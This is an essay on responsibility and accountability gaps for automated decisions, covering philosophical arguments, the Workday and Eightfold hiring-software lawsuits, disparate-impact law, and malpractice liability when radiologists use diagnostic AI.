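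One of these gaps can lead to another. If the engineers never considered drivers' incomes, they will have little to say when a driver asks why his earnings fell. But the gaps do not all have the same solution. Software that gives reasons might help the doctor talk to her patient, but it would not by itself give April anyone to blame. For this reason, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are wary of purely technical or purely legal fixes. They favour "meaningful human control", which means designing the whole system of people and machines to respond to the relevant human reasons. Baum and colleagues doubt that this would make anyone responsible for what fully autonomous systems do. They would often have a person make each decision, with the software giving reasons for its recommendation that the person can weigh.

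### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

In a hypothetical case, a hospital patient dies after the warning system fails to flag her. The developer trained the system on records from other hospitals, whose patients were younger on average. A committee at this hospital raised the threshold because nurses complained about false alarms. The computer department put off an update until after the holidays. The nurse on duty saw no warning and skipped an extra check. Each had a sensible reason, and the patient might have lived if any one of them had acted differently.

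This is the problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named in 1980. It arises when so many people contribute to an outcome that no one's contribution seems large enough to make them responsible for it. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, sets the problem aside because it is not specific to autonomous systems. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply, in effect, that these systems make it worse because they add developers, data suppliers and contractors to those involved.

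Kiener draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts, that there is too much responsibility. Following the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, he argues that one person's responsibility doesn't shrink when others share it, so the developer, the committee, the computer department and the nurse each owe the family an answer. The difficulty is practical, because the family can hardly question everybody, and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

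One way out is to hold the group responsible. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises an objection to this, which is that the people who develop an AI system come and go and have nothing in common except their involvement with it. This is a good objection to treating everyone who worked on the software as one group, but a poor one to holding the hospital responsible, because the hospital outlasts its committee members, has a budget and insurance, and can be sued. Hart's shipowner shows how the law decides in advance which organisation has to pay in such cases, so that nobody has to pick a culprit arbitrarily afterwards. Kiener's dilemma is harder to escape when several organisations are involved and each can point to a contract that puts the burden on another.

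Now suppose that the hospital disciplines the nurse. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases like this. A car's crumple zone protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a collision. In a moral crumple zone, the person closest to an automated system takes the blame for its failures, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. Rubel and colleagues connect Elish's idea with the work of Ben Wagner, who describes how a system's design can put people in this position. They have "responsibility but little agency" because they may have too little time to decide, too little training to judge the output, or so many routine cases that they stop paying attention.

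Whether the nurse is in a crumple zone depends on what she could have done. She deserves some of the blame if she walked past a patient who was visibly getting worse, whatever the software showed, but very little if the hospital had given her too many patients to check and told her to rely on the warnings. Unlike the many-hands problem, in which nobody stands out to the family, a crumple zone makes someone stand out for the wrong reason. It can also keep the hospital from having to explain its threshold, since the family and the press may think they have found the person responsible.

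### Agency laundering

The hospital's managers might also try something else. When the family asks why nobody noticed that the patient was deteriorating, they could say that the system did not flag her, as if that settled the matter. Rubel and colleagues call this agency laundering, by analogy with criminals who hide the source of their money by mixing it with the takings of a legitimate business. They set out five conditions. A person or organisation launders its agency when:

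1. it is morally responsible for some area of activity;
2. it gives something or somebody else a causal role in that area;
3. it suggests that this other thing or person has qualities such as neutrality or reliability;
4. it thereby obscures the extent of its own causal role; and
5. it therefore fails to account properly for events for which it is responsible.

Agency laundering doesn't require software. In one example, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject. He appoints a committee of people he knows oppose the subject, then tells its supporters that the committee decided. Another head of department leaves the decision to a committee because he believes in running the department democratically, although he can guess the outcome. Only the first is laundering his agency. The second has to account only for setting up the committee, and he hides nothing about that decision.

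They apply the same test to two of Uber's methods for keeping drivers on the road. The app might tell a driver that he is close to his goal of earning $50 for the shift, or offer him the next trip before he has finished the current one. Some critics find this manipulative, but Rubel and colleagues do not count it as laundering, because anyone can see that Uber is encouraging drivers to continue, and the company has said so.

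They take a different view of surge pricing, which raises fares when there are many riders and few drivers. Uber's app tells drivers when it expects a surge, for example on New Year's Eve. In an invented example, an area has 60 drivers for 100 requests, and the forecast brings in another 40. Every rider now has a driver, so the surge disappears and the drivers who came for higher fares get ordinary ones. Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder, said of surge pricing when he was chief executive, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." But Uber wrote the pricing rule, made the forecast and sent the message that brought the drivers in. A driver who feels tricked has good reason to ask Uber about all of this, and attributing the price to the market directs his question away from the company.

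Some honest forecasts also defeat themselves. If a radio station reports that a side road is clear, enough drivers may take it to cause a jam. But the station does not run the road or profit from the jam, while Uber controls the fares and benefits when more drivers turn up. The accusation against Uber would be much weaker if the app told drivers plainly that the surge might vanish as they arrived. Uber may not have intended to mislead anyone, and Rubel and colleagues leave open whether an organisation can launder its agency without meaning to.

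Their account also bears on Matthias's argument, because a company can launder its agency by claiming that there is a responsibility gap. They imagine a manufacturer whose learning toy knocks over a small child. If the company sold the toy without testing for this, and then says that machine learning is too opaque for anyone to have foreseen the accident, it is using the idea of a gap to hide the fact that somebody was responsible.

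### Doubts about whether the gap exists or matters

Some philosophers think the worry is misplaced. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that technology creates no such gap because moral responsibility is a flexible process that can adapt to new technology. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, see an older dispute behind the debate, over whether attitudes such as resentment and gratitude respond to facts about who is responsible, or whether being responsible is partly a matter of how people treat one another. On the second view, it is easier to see how people could close a gap by changing their practices.

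Tigard is probably right that practices can adapt, but somebody has to adapt them. That possibility is little help to an applicant whom software rejects this week, unless there is already a rule on who must reply to her.

Königs makes a more specific challenge. He defines a responsibility gap as a case in which an autonomous system's autonomy makes it unfair to blame anyone for what the system did. He imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to reduce the risks, and it injures bystanders. She is obviously to blame, even though she could not have predicted exactly what it would do. So autonomy does not excuse carelessness, let alone malice. Believers in gaps must therefore describe careful conduct that would be blameless if an autonomous system caused the harm, but blameworthy if an ordinary machine did. Königs says they have not done so, though he does not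 rule out that they could.

He also thinks such gaps would be less worrying than they sound. If careless people remain blameworthy, they still have a reason to take care, which weakens the usual fear that people will not bother to prevent harm if nobody is responsible for it.

Champagne replies in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, just as a calamity is, so he thinks anyone who says that such gaps exist but don't matter has misunderstood the words. This settles very little, because Königs does not build the need for a responsible person into his definition, and he says in a note that if he did, he would deny that such gaps exist. Champagne also argues that even a careful manufacturer cannot foresee what a truly autonomous robot will do. But he means autonomy in a sense close to free will, which no CV-ranking program or dispatch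 system has.

Baum and colleagues have a better reply. Suppose that only the developer of April's ranking system could have foreseen that it would discriminate. Then many employers could use it carelessly, with nothing to fear unless the product disappeared from the market. Königs could answer, it seems correctly, that an employer who buys such a system without asking how the developer tested it is also careless, and therefore blameworthy. But April would have to show what the employer asked and what the developer knew, and she has no access to either. The threat of blame puts little pressure on people whose carelessness is unlikely to be discovered. So although Königs gives good reasons to think that Matthias's gap is rare, he does not show that accountability gaps are rare.

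Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) go further and argue in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making* that there is something good about responsibility gaps. They imagine a government deciding whether officials or an AI system should process applications for financial aid, where both make about the same number and kinds of mistakes. If an official wrongly refuses an applicant, she loses money she was owed, and the official has wronged her. He may face blame, punishment and a bad conscience, but the authors think that wronging someone is bad for him even without these effects. If your daughter Anna and another girl, Dora, injured each other in a fight, and nobody could ever find out which of them attacked and which defended herself, you would still hope that Anna was not the attacker. If the AI system makes the mistake, the applicant is no worse off than if an official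 had made it, and nobody has to be a wrongdoer.

They claim only that this is one reason in favour of such gaps, and other reasons may outweigh it. The benefit goes to the official, while the refused applicant gets nothing and may be worse off if the mistake becomes harder to correct. But the government could spare individual officials the blame and still avoid a gap in accountability by setting up an appeals office that explains refusals, corrects mistakes and can order the agency to change its system.

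### Nobody responsible, or nobody within reach

When nobody answers for an automated decision, either nobody meets the conditions for responsibility, or somebody does but the affected person cannot identify, question or sanction them. Finding out which requires asking who chose the system, its data and its threshold, what they knew about its errors, and what they did about them.

If everyone took reasonable care, nobody is to blame, and someone will have to answer for the harm on other grounds. The law can make a company pay for damage whether or not it was at fault, as it does with Hart's shipowner. People can also volunteer. In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener asked whether people could take responsibility for a system's harm just by declaring it. Critics objected that a declaration cannot create responsibility where none existed. Kiener can reply with his later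 view, on which these people were answerable from the start and volunteering removes the unfairness of singling them out. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, Trystan Goetze compares developers and deployers to parents, who are expected to apologise and put things right when their child breaks a window, even if they could not have prevented it.

Even if somebody was responsible, accountability can fail in three ways. An applicant may not know which company's software scored her, or that software scored her at all. OQ knew that SCHUFA had scored her, but could not get it to reveal the factors and their weights. A driver may know who closed his account and why, but find no one with the power to make the platform reopen it. These problems need different remedies. Requiring the platform to explain its decisions more fully, for example, would do little for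 the driver.

Matthias seems to have moved towards this second kind of problem. His 2004 article was about what programmers can know and control. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), he said that closing the gap meant tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

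## Who answers to a rejected job applicant

April, the applicant whom an automated system ranked last, would probably first ask the employer why. The employer can tell her that the software screened her out, while the developer can say that it only supplies the software and the employer decides whom to reject. Many people in her position never hear either answer because nobody has told them that software was involved. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report, gives this as one likely reason why there have been so few lawsuits over hiring software.

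Applicants in two California cases are trying to hold the developers of hiring software accountable. Those in *Mobley v. Workday* say that Workday's software discriminates, and those in *Kistler v. Eightfold* say that Eightfold compiled reports on them without their knowledge. The Workday case is nearly four years old and has produced several important rulings, but no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

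### Discrimination without intent

April probably can't show that anyone meant to reject her for being a Black woman, but US law does not always require her to. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination in employment by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court applied it to a company that required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with performing the jobs, and both kept out more Black people than white people. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still held that the requirements were unlawful.

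This is liability for disparate impact, which means that a rule or tool, neutral on its face, disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department memorandum that is hostile to the idea, sets out how such a case proceeds:

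1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Suppose a ranking tool marks applicants down for gaps in employment, and this pushes more women than men below the cut-off. An applicant would have to show that the tool caused the difference, rather than something else, such as where the employer advertised. The employer would then have to show that gaps matter for the job. If the employer did so, the applicant could try to prove that the tool picks equally good staff when it ignores gaps.

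This procedure does not require anyone to be at fault, so it could avoid the culpability gap in April's case. It also makes the employer an obvious defendant. The judge in the Workday case remarked that an employer cannot escape liability by handing hiring to a third party, according to Mondaq's *California Federal Court Denies Motion to Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*. Connecticut's SB 5, in force since 1 October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

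Suing the employer is difficult because one rejection proves very little. If the same software has scored an applicant at a hundred companies, any pattern in the rejections shows up only across all of them, and the developer is the only party those companies have in common.

### Derek Mobley's hundred rejections

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with a disability. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening software and been rejected every time. Some rejections allegedly arrived within hours (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). His CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, so software could infer his race even if he didn't state it. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

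Mobley's hundred rejections are a good reason to examine Workday's software, but they can't show that it caused them. According to a Workday witness cited by the plaintiffs, people submitted more than 356 million applications through the company's recruiting software in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If each of Mobley's applications had independently had that chance, about one applicant in 2,700 would be rejected 100 times in a row. But if his chance was 1 in 100 each time, as it might be for popular jobs, this would happen to more than a third of people like him.

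### The developer as the employer's agent

The federal discrimination laws cover employers, employment agencies and agents of employers. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency. In the legal sense, an agency finds workers for employers or jobs for workers, and screening people who have already applied is something else. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. She did accept that Workday could be the employers' agent, and the argument for this goes roughly as follows:

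1. The law forbids discrimination by an employer's agents as well as by the employer.
2. A company is an agent, and can be liable in its own right, if an employer has delegated to it functions that employers traditionally exercise. (The National Law Review traces this test to a federal appeals court decision of 1984.)
3. Rejecting applicants and choosing who goes forward are such functions.
4. Workday's customers have delegated part of this work to its software.
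5. Workday is therefore their agent when its software screens applicants, and must answer for any unlawful discrimination in the screening.

Lin accepted the fourth premise only as a plausible allegation, because at that stage a judge takes the facts in the complaint as true. She distinguished software that applies an employer's criteria "in a rote way" from software that takes part in the decision by recommending some people and rejecting others. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and refuses to interview anyone above a cut-off, the spreadsheet's maker is not liable. By that reasoning, the employer alone is responsible for a kill question, but the developer may share responsibility for a match score. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* notes how much the ruling relied on the degree of decision-making authority that the software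 allegedly had.

Workday is asking a judge to block a class action by rejected applicants. In a filing of 10 November 2026, it called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that each customer turns on and configures the features, and that the customer's recruiters choose whom to reject. It concludes that a court could only decide job by job whether Workday acted as the employer's agent.

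This is convincing for an employer that switched on the match grades and never looked at them, since it delegated nothing. It is much less convincing for one that received 2,000 applications and opened only those graded "strong". That employer was free to read the rest but let the software sift them, and a recruiter later clicking "reject" hardly changes this. So the fourth premise is probably true of some of Workday's customers and false of others. This makes the agency theory harder to apply to thousands of vacancies at once, though it doesn't defeat it.

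### One lawsuit or 15,000

In May 2025 Lin provisionally let Mobley's age claim proceed as a collective action, a lawsuit that people in a similar position can choose to join. Anyone aged 40 or over could join if they had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". Lin explained in her order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California that the quoted phrase covers people whom the AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend for hire, if the employer received the result or the software rejected them automatically.

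Workday objected that it doesn't recommend applicants, so the group had no members. Lin pointed out that Workday's website advertised "job recommendations", and said that someone with a "low" match grade could qualify as a member. Workday also told her that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period. She replied, in effect, that the number of people allegedly discriminated against didn't excuse a company from notifying them.

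Lin treated the claims together mainly because all these applicants allegedly had to compete on an unequal footing. If the software marks older people down, they all faced that disadvantage, however much weight a particular employer gave the result. They can seek an order stopping the practice without showing that they were qualified, although they might have to show it to get compensation. This reasoning works well for deciding whether the software is biased, which is a question about the system, but it doesn't settle whether each employer delegated anything to Workday. Lin left such differences between employers for later, because the test at this first stage was only a little stricter than plausibility.

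More than 15,000 people have since joined. On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs also asked for permission to bring class actions, which would represent applicants without each having to sign up. Bot Mutiny reports that the proposed classes allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. In its November filings Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age group, whose members would then have to sue individually. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

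Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000. This objection is serious, because someone the software never scored has no claim. Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This objection is weaker, because most applications end in rejection or silence anyway. The relevant question is whether older applicants did worse than younger ones where the features were on. Answering it requires the applicants' ages, and Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained don't include it.

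### Who holds the evidence

Two rulings of 29 May 2026 help explain why the plaintiffs are short of data. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler decided that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, explain that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated them and used the results in their work. This protection has some merit, since companies might test less if every bad result could end up in court. But Workday says publicly that it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they "do not harm protected groups", and the plaintiffs cannot check that claim. If Workday relied on those tests as a defence at trial, it would generally have to disclose them.

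Beeler also held that Workday could not be forced to produce its customers' applicant records. A party to a lawsuit only has to produce what it controls, and Workday's standard contract gives customers ownership of their data, according to CDF Labor Law (2026). Employers want this clause so that a supplier cannot treat their applicants' files as its own. But it also means that Workday, whose software ran at all these employers, does not have to produce the records, and each employer holds only its own. The plaintiffs would presumably have to approach employers separately, and Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software.

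The obstacle may be temporary. In 2025, when Lin considered how to notify applicants, she observed that Workday's contracts let it access applicants' personal data under a court order, and that graduation dates could often be used to estimate age.

Contracts can also decide who pays. In an indemnity clause, one company promises to cover another's losses from certain lawsuits. An employer might negotiate one before it buys screening software, or a developer might insist on one that protects the developer instead. Neither clause normally stops an applicant from suing either company, since she never agreed to it. But a clause can make the protected company less careful. For example, an employer that expects the developer to pay has less reason to ask how the developer tested the software.

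### Which laws protect applicants

Workday also argued that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which clearly protects employees against disparate impact, does not protect applicants in the same way, because Congress considered but never passed an amendment that would have explicitly covered them. Lin disagreed on 6 March 2026. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, calls Workday's arguments "sketchy" and says that accepting them would let employers adopt discriminatory hiring policies that nobody could challenge.

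Workday's position is stronger than that suggests. HR Dive (2026) reports that two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have sided with its reading. Their rulings don't bind federal courts in California, which fall under the Ninth Circuit. In July, Lin refused to let Workday take the question there immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday could still raise it on appeal after a final judgment, so the 15,000 could prove that the software is biased against older people and then lose on this point.

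State law may give applicants a second route. In March Lin dismissed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act because the complaint did not connect them to the state. The plaintiffs then alleged that Workday designs and controls its tools from its California headquarters, and on 22 June she let the claims proceed, even for people who live and applied for jobs elsewhere. Workday also argued that its liability should depend on whether its customers were liable. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that Lin rejected this argument because, under a 2023 decision by the state's supreme court, an agent is directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf. An applicant can therefore sue Workday without first winning a case against the employer.

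California's civil rights regulator has taken a similar position. Its employment rules, in force since October 2025, define an agent as anyone who exercises, on an employer's behalf, a function traditionally exercised by the employer, and they expressly count screening applicants with an automated system as such a function. (The state's separate rules on automated decisions take effect in 2027.) A developer could still argue that its software merely carried out the employer's instructions, but it could not argue that the law leaves out companies like it.

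The June ruling also revived a disability claim by another plaintiff, Jill Hughes. Lin had dismissed it in March because the complaint gave no facts about how software could discriminate against people with physical disabilities. Bussing had likewise doubted that a screening tool could tell that someone had cancer or asthma. The new version of the complaint suggests that a tool could discriminate without knowing the diagnosis, because breaks in employment, medical leave and patterns that fit treatment and recovery can act as proxies, facts that tend to go together with a protected characteristic. A tool that marks down a two-year gap may treat a cancer survivor and a traveller alike, but people with serious illnesses are more likely to have such gaps. It has not yet been proved that Workday's tools do this.

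### The federal government steps back

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal discrimination law, supported Mobley in 2024. It cited its own guidance on checking hiring algorithms for disparate impact but later deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in a memorandum that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional.

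The Office of Legal Counsel mainly argues that disparate-impact liability pushes employers to make decisions based on race. It relies on *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the Supreme Court held that the city of New Haven violated Title VII by discarding the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Office infers that an employer who sees unequal results risks a lawsuit whether it keeps the test or drops it for racial reasons.

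The dilemma is real for an employer that has already scored its applicants. It is less severe for a developer that checks before release whether a criterion predicts performance and removes it for everyone if it doesn't, because the developer then has a reason for the change that is unrelated to race. But under the memorandum, even neutral changes count as discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance, so a developer that looked for the criterion because of a racial disparity might still worry.

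The memorandum would also make the second step of a disparate-impact case very easy for employers, who would only have to show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Software that compares the skills in a CV with those in a job advertisement would almost always pass, even if it compared them badly. This is hard to reconcile with the statute's words "business necessity", or with *Griggs*, in which the employer lost because its requirements had too little to do with the work.

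Courts don't have to accept any of this. *The Death of Disparate Impact* (Epstein Becker Green) points out that the opinion binds only the EEOC, and *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (Zheliabovskii, 2026) notes that applicants can still bring their own cases. The opinion concerns Title VII, which covers Mobley's race claim but not his age claim or the claims under California law. The retreat could still affect the age claim indirectly. One of Lin's reasons for extending the age law to applicants was that the EEOC had long read it that way, and that reason would lose force if the agency changed its reading.

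A federal agency can investigate an employer on behalf of applicants who don't know that software scored them. When the agency stops doing this, the more immediate effect is that enforcement of these federal laws depends largely on cases brought by applicants who find out for themselves.

### *Kistler v. Eightfold* and the right to see a score

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI in January 2026 over this lack of knowledge. "I think I deserve to know what's being collected about me," Kistler told the New York Times. Eightfold's software scores and ranks applicants for large employers, and LegalReader's *Job-Seekers Sue Eightfold AI for “Gatekeeping” Resumes* (2026) names Microsoft and PayPal among its customers. The complaint alleges that the company scraped personal data on more than a billion workers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law*.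 Akin's account of the case, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), says Eightfold also labelled applicants with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before any person had read their applications.

The two women argue that Eightfold's match score is a "consumer report" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, and that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, like the companies that compile credit files or background checks. If they are right, an employer needs an applicant's permission to obtain the report and has to give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. The agency has to show her its file on request and investigate anything she disputes in it. The women do not allege bias. These duties are owed to every applicant, so an applicant doesn't have to belong to a disadvantaged group or produce statistics about one.

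Much will probably depend on where the data come from. If software only compares the CV an applicant submitted with the job advertisement, its score looks like part of the employer's own assessment. If the developer adds information gathered elsewhere, the result looks more like a background check. Mintz (2015) describes an earlier case in which jobseekers sued LinkedIn over a feature that showed recruiters people who had once worked at the same company as an applicant and might serve as references. A federal court in California dismissed the claims, partly because users had given LinkedIn their work histories in order to share them. Eightfold could make the same argument about public profiles, but people who publish a work history have not obviously agreed to let a company they have never heard of use it to make predictions about them.

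Eightfold moved the case to federal court in March 2026 and had until 20 April to ask for its dismissal, according to AI CERTs. If the plaintiffs won completely, an applicant could correct a wrong job title or a missing degree in her file. But if every fact in the file were right and the software still scored her low, she could dispute only the score itself, and for that she would need a case like Mobley's.

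## Who answers to an injured patient

A man hits his head and goes to a hospital, where a radiologist reads his CT scan with the help of software designed to detect bleeding. She reports none, but there is a bleed, and by the next morning he has permanent brain damage. He is better placed than April because he knows that something went wrong and which hospital treated him, and his records show who signed the report. But he may not know that software also analyzed the scan, or whether it detected the bleed.

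The radiologist, the hospital and the software's developer may each have to compensate the injured patient. He generally has to prove carelessness to win against the radiologist or the hospital. Against the developer, he can also argue that the product was defective, which shifts attention from the company's conduct to the software.

### The radiologist's duty

In the United States, a patient who sues for malpractice must prove that the radiologist owed him a duty of care, that she fell below the standard of care, and that this caused his injury. The standard of care is what a reasonably competent radiologist would have done in the same circumstances. Jurors can't tell from the scan whether she met that standard, so each side calls expert witnesses. A missed bleed does not prove negligence, because competent radiologists also miss some.

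Whether the radiologist was careless depends partly on whether the software flagged the bleed. If it did, a competent colleague would have looked at that part of the scan again, and the flag may remain on file as evidence that she was warned. If the software missed the bleed too, she can argue that it was hard to see. She can't simply blame the software, because reading the scan was her job.

The patient also has to show that an earlier diagnosis would have helped. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late diagnosis of lung cancer had allegedly cut a man's chance of surviving for five years from 39% to 25%. He would probably have died anyway, so under the ordinary test the delay did not cause his death. Washington's Supreme Court still let a jury consider the lost chance. Some other states reject such claims, so a radiologist there could carelessly overlook tumours in several patients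 with poor odds, and their families might get nothing.

### Accepting or rejecting the software's advice

A clinician can go wrong by following the software or by ignoring it:

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician accepts it | The patient gets the right care and has no reason to sue | The patient may come to harm, and the clinician has to explain why she missed the error |
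| Clinician rejects it | The patient may come to harm, and the file may show that she dismissed a correct warning | She protects the patient, and probably nobody notices |

The doctor has to accept or reject the software's flag before she knows whether it is correct. If half of the flags are false alarms, rejecting a flag is right half the time. But a single mistaken rejection can lead to a lawsuit in which the flag is the main exhibit, while her correct rejections injure no one. She could protect herself by ordering another scan after every flag, but that would cost money, delay other patients and expose some people to needless radiation.

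The law also discourages doctors from using AI where it might improve on their own judgment. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes an argument that doctors who follow standard care are generally safe from liability, so the "safest" way to use AI is to confirm what they would have done anyway. If a program correctly recommends a higher dose of a drug than usual, a doctor who follows it departs from standard care, and the patient's lawyer has an easy argument if the patient comes to harm.

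It is harder to know when to trust advice if the software can't show its reasons. Mishra, in *Black-box AI in Medicine*, accepts that relying on wrong advice and ignoring right advice can both hurt patients, but argues that accountable use does not require an explanation of the model's reasoning. The radiologist could, for instance, defend relying on the software by showing how well it had performed on similar scans. This would account for her decision, which is what the patient is asking about. She can do this only if somebody has measured the software's performance and told her the results.

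### How mock jurors judge the same mistake

Kevin Tobia and colleagues tested these legal predictions on the public in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). They gave each person in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults one of four stories about a doctor who used AI to choose a treatment. The AI recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation. In all four stories, the patient was harmed.

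Doctors who accepted AI advice to give standard care fared better with jurors than those who rejected it, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*. But doctors who rejected non-standard advice and gave standard care got no similar protection. Jurors seem to consider whether a doctor followed the software as well as whether the care was standard, so a doctor who takes unusual advice may be less likely to be held liable than lawyers assumed.

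In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested a case much like that of the man with the head injury. They gave 1,334 US adults stories in which a radiologist missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The five versions differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate. AZmed, which sells radiology software, reports that 72.9% held the radiologist liable for the missed bleed when the AI had found it, compared with 50.0% when the AI had missed it too. For lung cancer, it reports 78.7% and 63.5%.

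The radiologist made the same mistake each time. Still, the participants were not being unreasonable, since someone who has been warned has more reason to look again. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein concludes that missing something the AI correctly finds could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

Telling participants that half of the AI's positive findings were false reduced the share who blamed the radiologist in the bleed case from 72.9% to 48.8%. These participants may have been too lenient. If one scan in 20 shows a bleed, and the AI's flags are right half the time, a flagged scan is ten times as likely as the average scan to show one, which is a good reason for a second look. But the result gives radiologists a strong reason to learn the AI's error rate and present it to a jury.

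Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a study, announced in March 2026, in which nearly 300 mock jurors, split into two groups, considered a brain bleed that a radiologist had missed on a CT scan. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, but only 53% did when the radiologist had reviewed it twice and still missed the bleed. If a second reading takes two minutes, however, a radiologist with 60 scans a day needs two more hours.

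People who read a short story on their own may judge differently from jurors who hear experts and argue with one another. Most malpractice claims end before a jury decides them, but the studies still matter for those claims because lawyers consider what a jury might do when they settle. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the 2026 study, says its results could help with settlements and with decisions about which software to buy and how doctors should work with it.

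### The hospital's own duty

A hospital is normally liable for its employees' negligence. Many American radiologists work for separate companies, so the hospital may argue that the radiologist was not its employee. Courts often reject that defence if the patient reasonably believed the radiologist was hospital staff.

The hospital also has duties of its own. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), an 18-year-old lost part of his leg after a doctor applied a cast badly and nurses failed to respond properly to signs of poor circulation. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the hospital, which had argued that treatment was the doctor's responsibility. By the same reasoning, a hospital that uses diagnostic software should take reasonable care in choosing it, setting its threshold, training staff, installing updates and noticing when it fails.

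Suppose the developer tested the software on scans from newer machines, and it misses twice as many bleeds on this hospital's old scanner. If radiologists had complained about this for months, the patient may have a better case against the hospital than against the radiologist who read his scan.

He would have to prove it, though, and hospitals have no customary way to test software yet, so experts can disagree about what a reasonable hospital does. The best evidence may be in the minutes of a committee that reviews errors, but many states keep such reviews confidential so that staff will speak frankly. Without that evidence, the radiologist may become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the hospital's choices.

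Contracts can make the hospital's position worse. A developer's licence may disclaim any promise about accuracy, cap the damages the developer must pay, and state that clinicians make all final decisions. As with Workday and employers, these terms don't normally bind the patient, but they can leave the hospital paying for errors in a model it can't inspect or repair.

### The developer and its product

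If the software flagged the bleed, the developer bears little responsibility, unless the software produced so many false alarms that radiologists stopped paying attention. If the software missed the bleed, the patient can try to sue under product liability law. American courts have often treated software as a service or as information, which would rule out such a claim, but they are becoming more flexible. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over the design of its app, but not over the ideas expressed in it.

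The patient then has to prove that the software was defective, and a single error is not enough to prove that. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software misses 8 bleeds in 100 and radiologists working alone miss 12. The patient had one of the 8, but the software may still be as good as any on the market. In many states he would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, such as a lower threshold that caught three more bleeds in 100 without giving radiologists too many false alarms. He could also argue that the software did much worse on patients like him and that the developer failed to warn of this. The developer holds most of the test results needed to settle either point.

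The patient also has to prove that the defect caused his injury. The developer will say that the radiologist should have seen the bleed herself. If she ignored the software and read the scan alone, its failure to flag the bleed made no difference. A claim that the developer failed to warn the patient is also difficult, because makers of drugs and devices can usually meet their duty to warn by informing the doctor, under what US lawyers call the learned intermediary doctrine. The patient could therefore lose if the developer told the hospital about a weakness, even if nobody told him.

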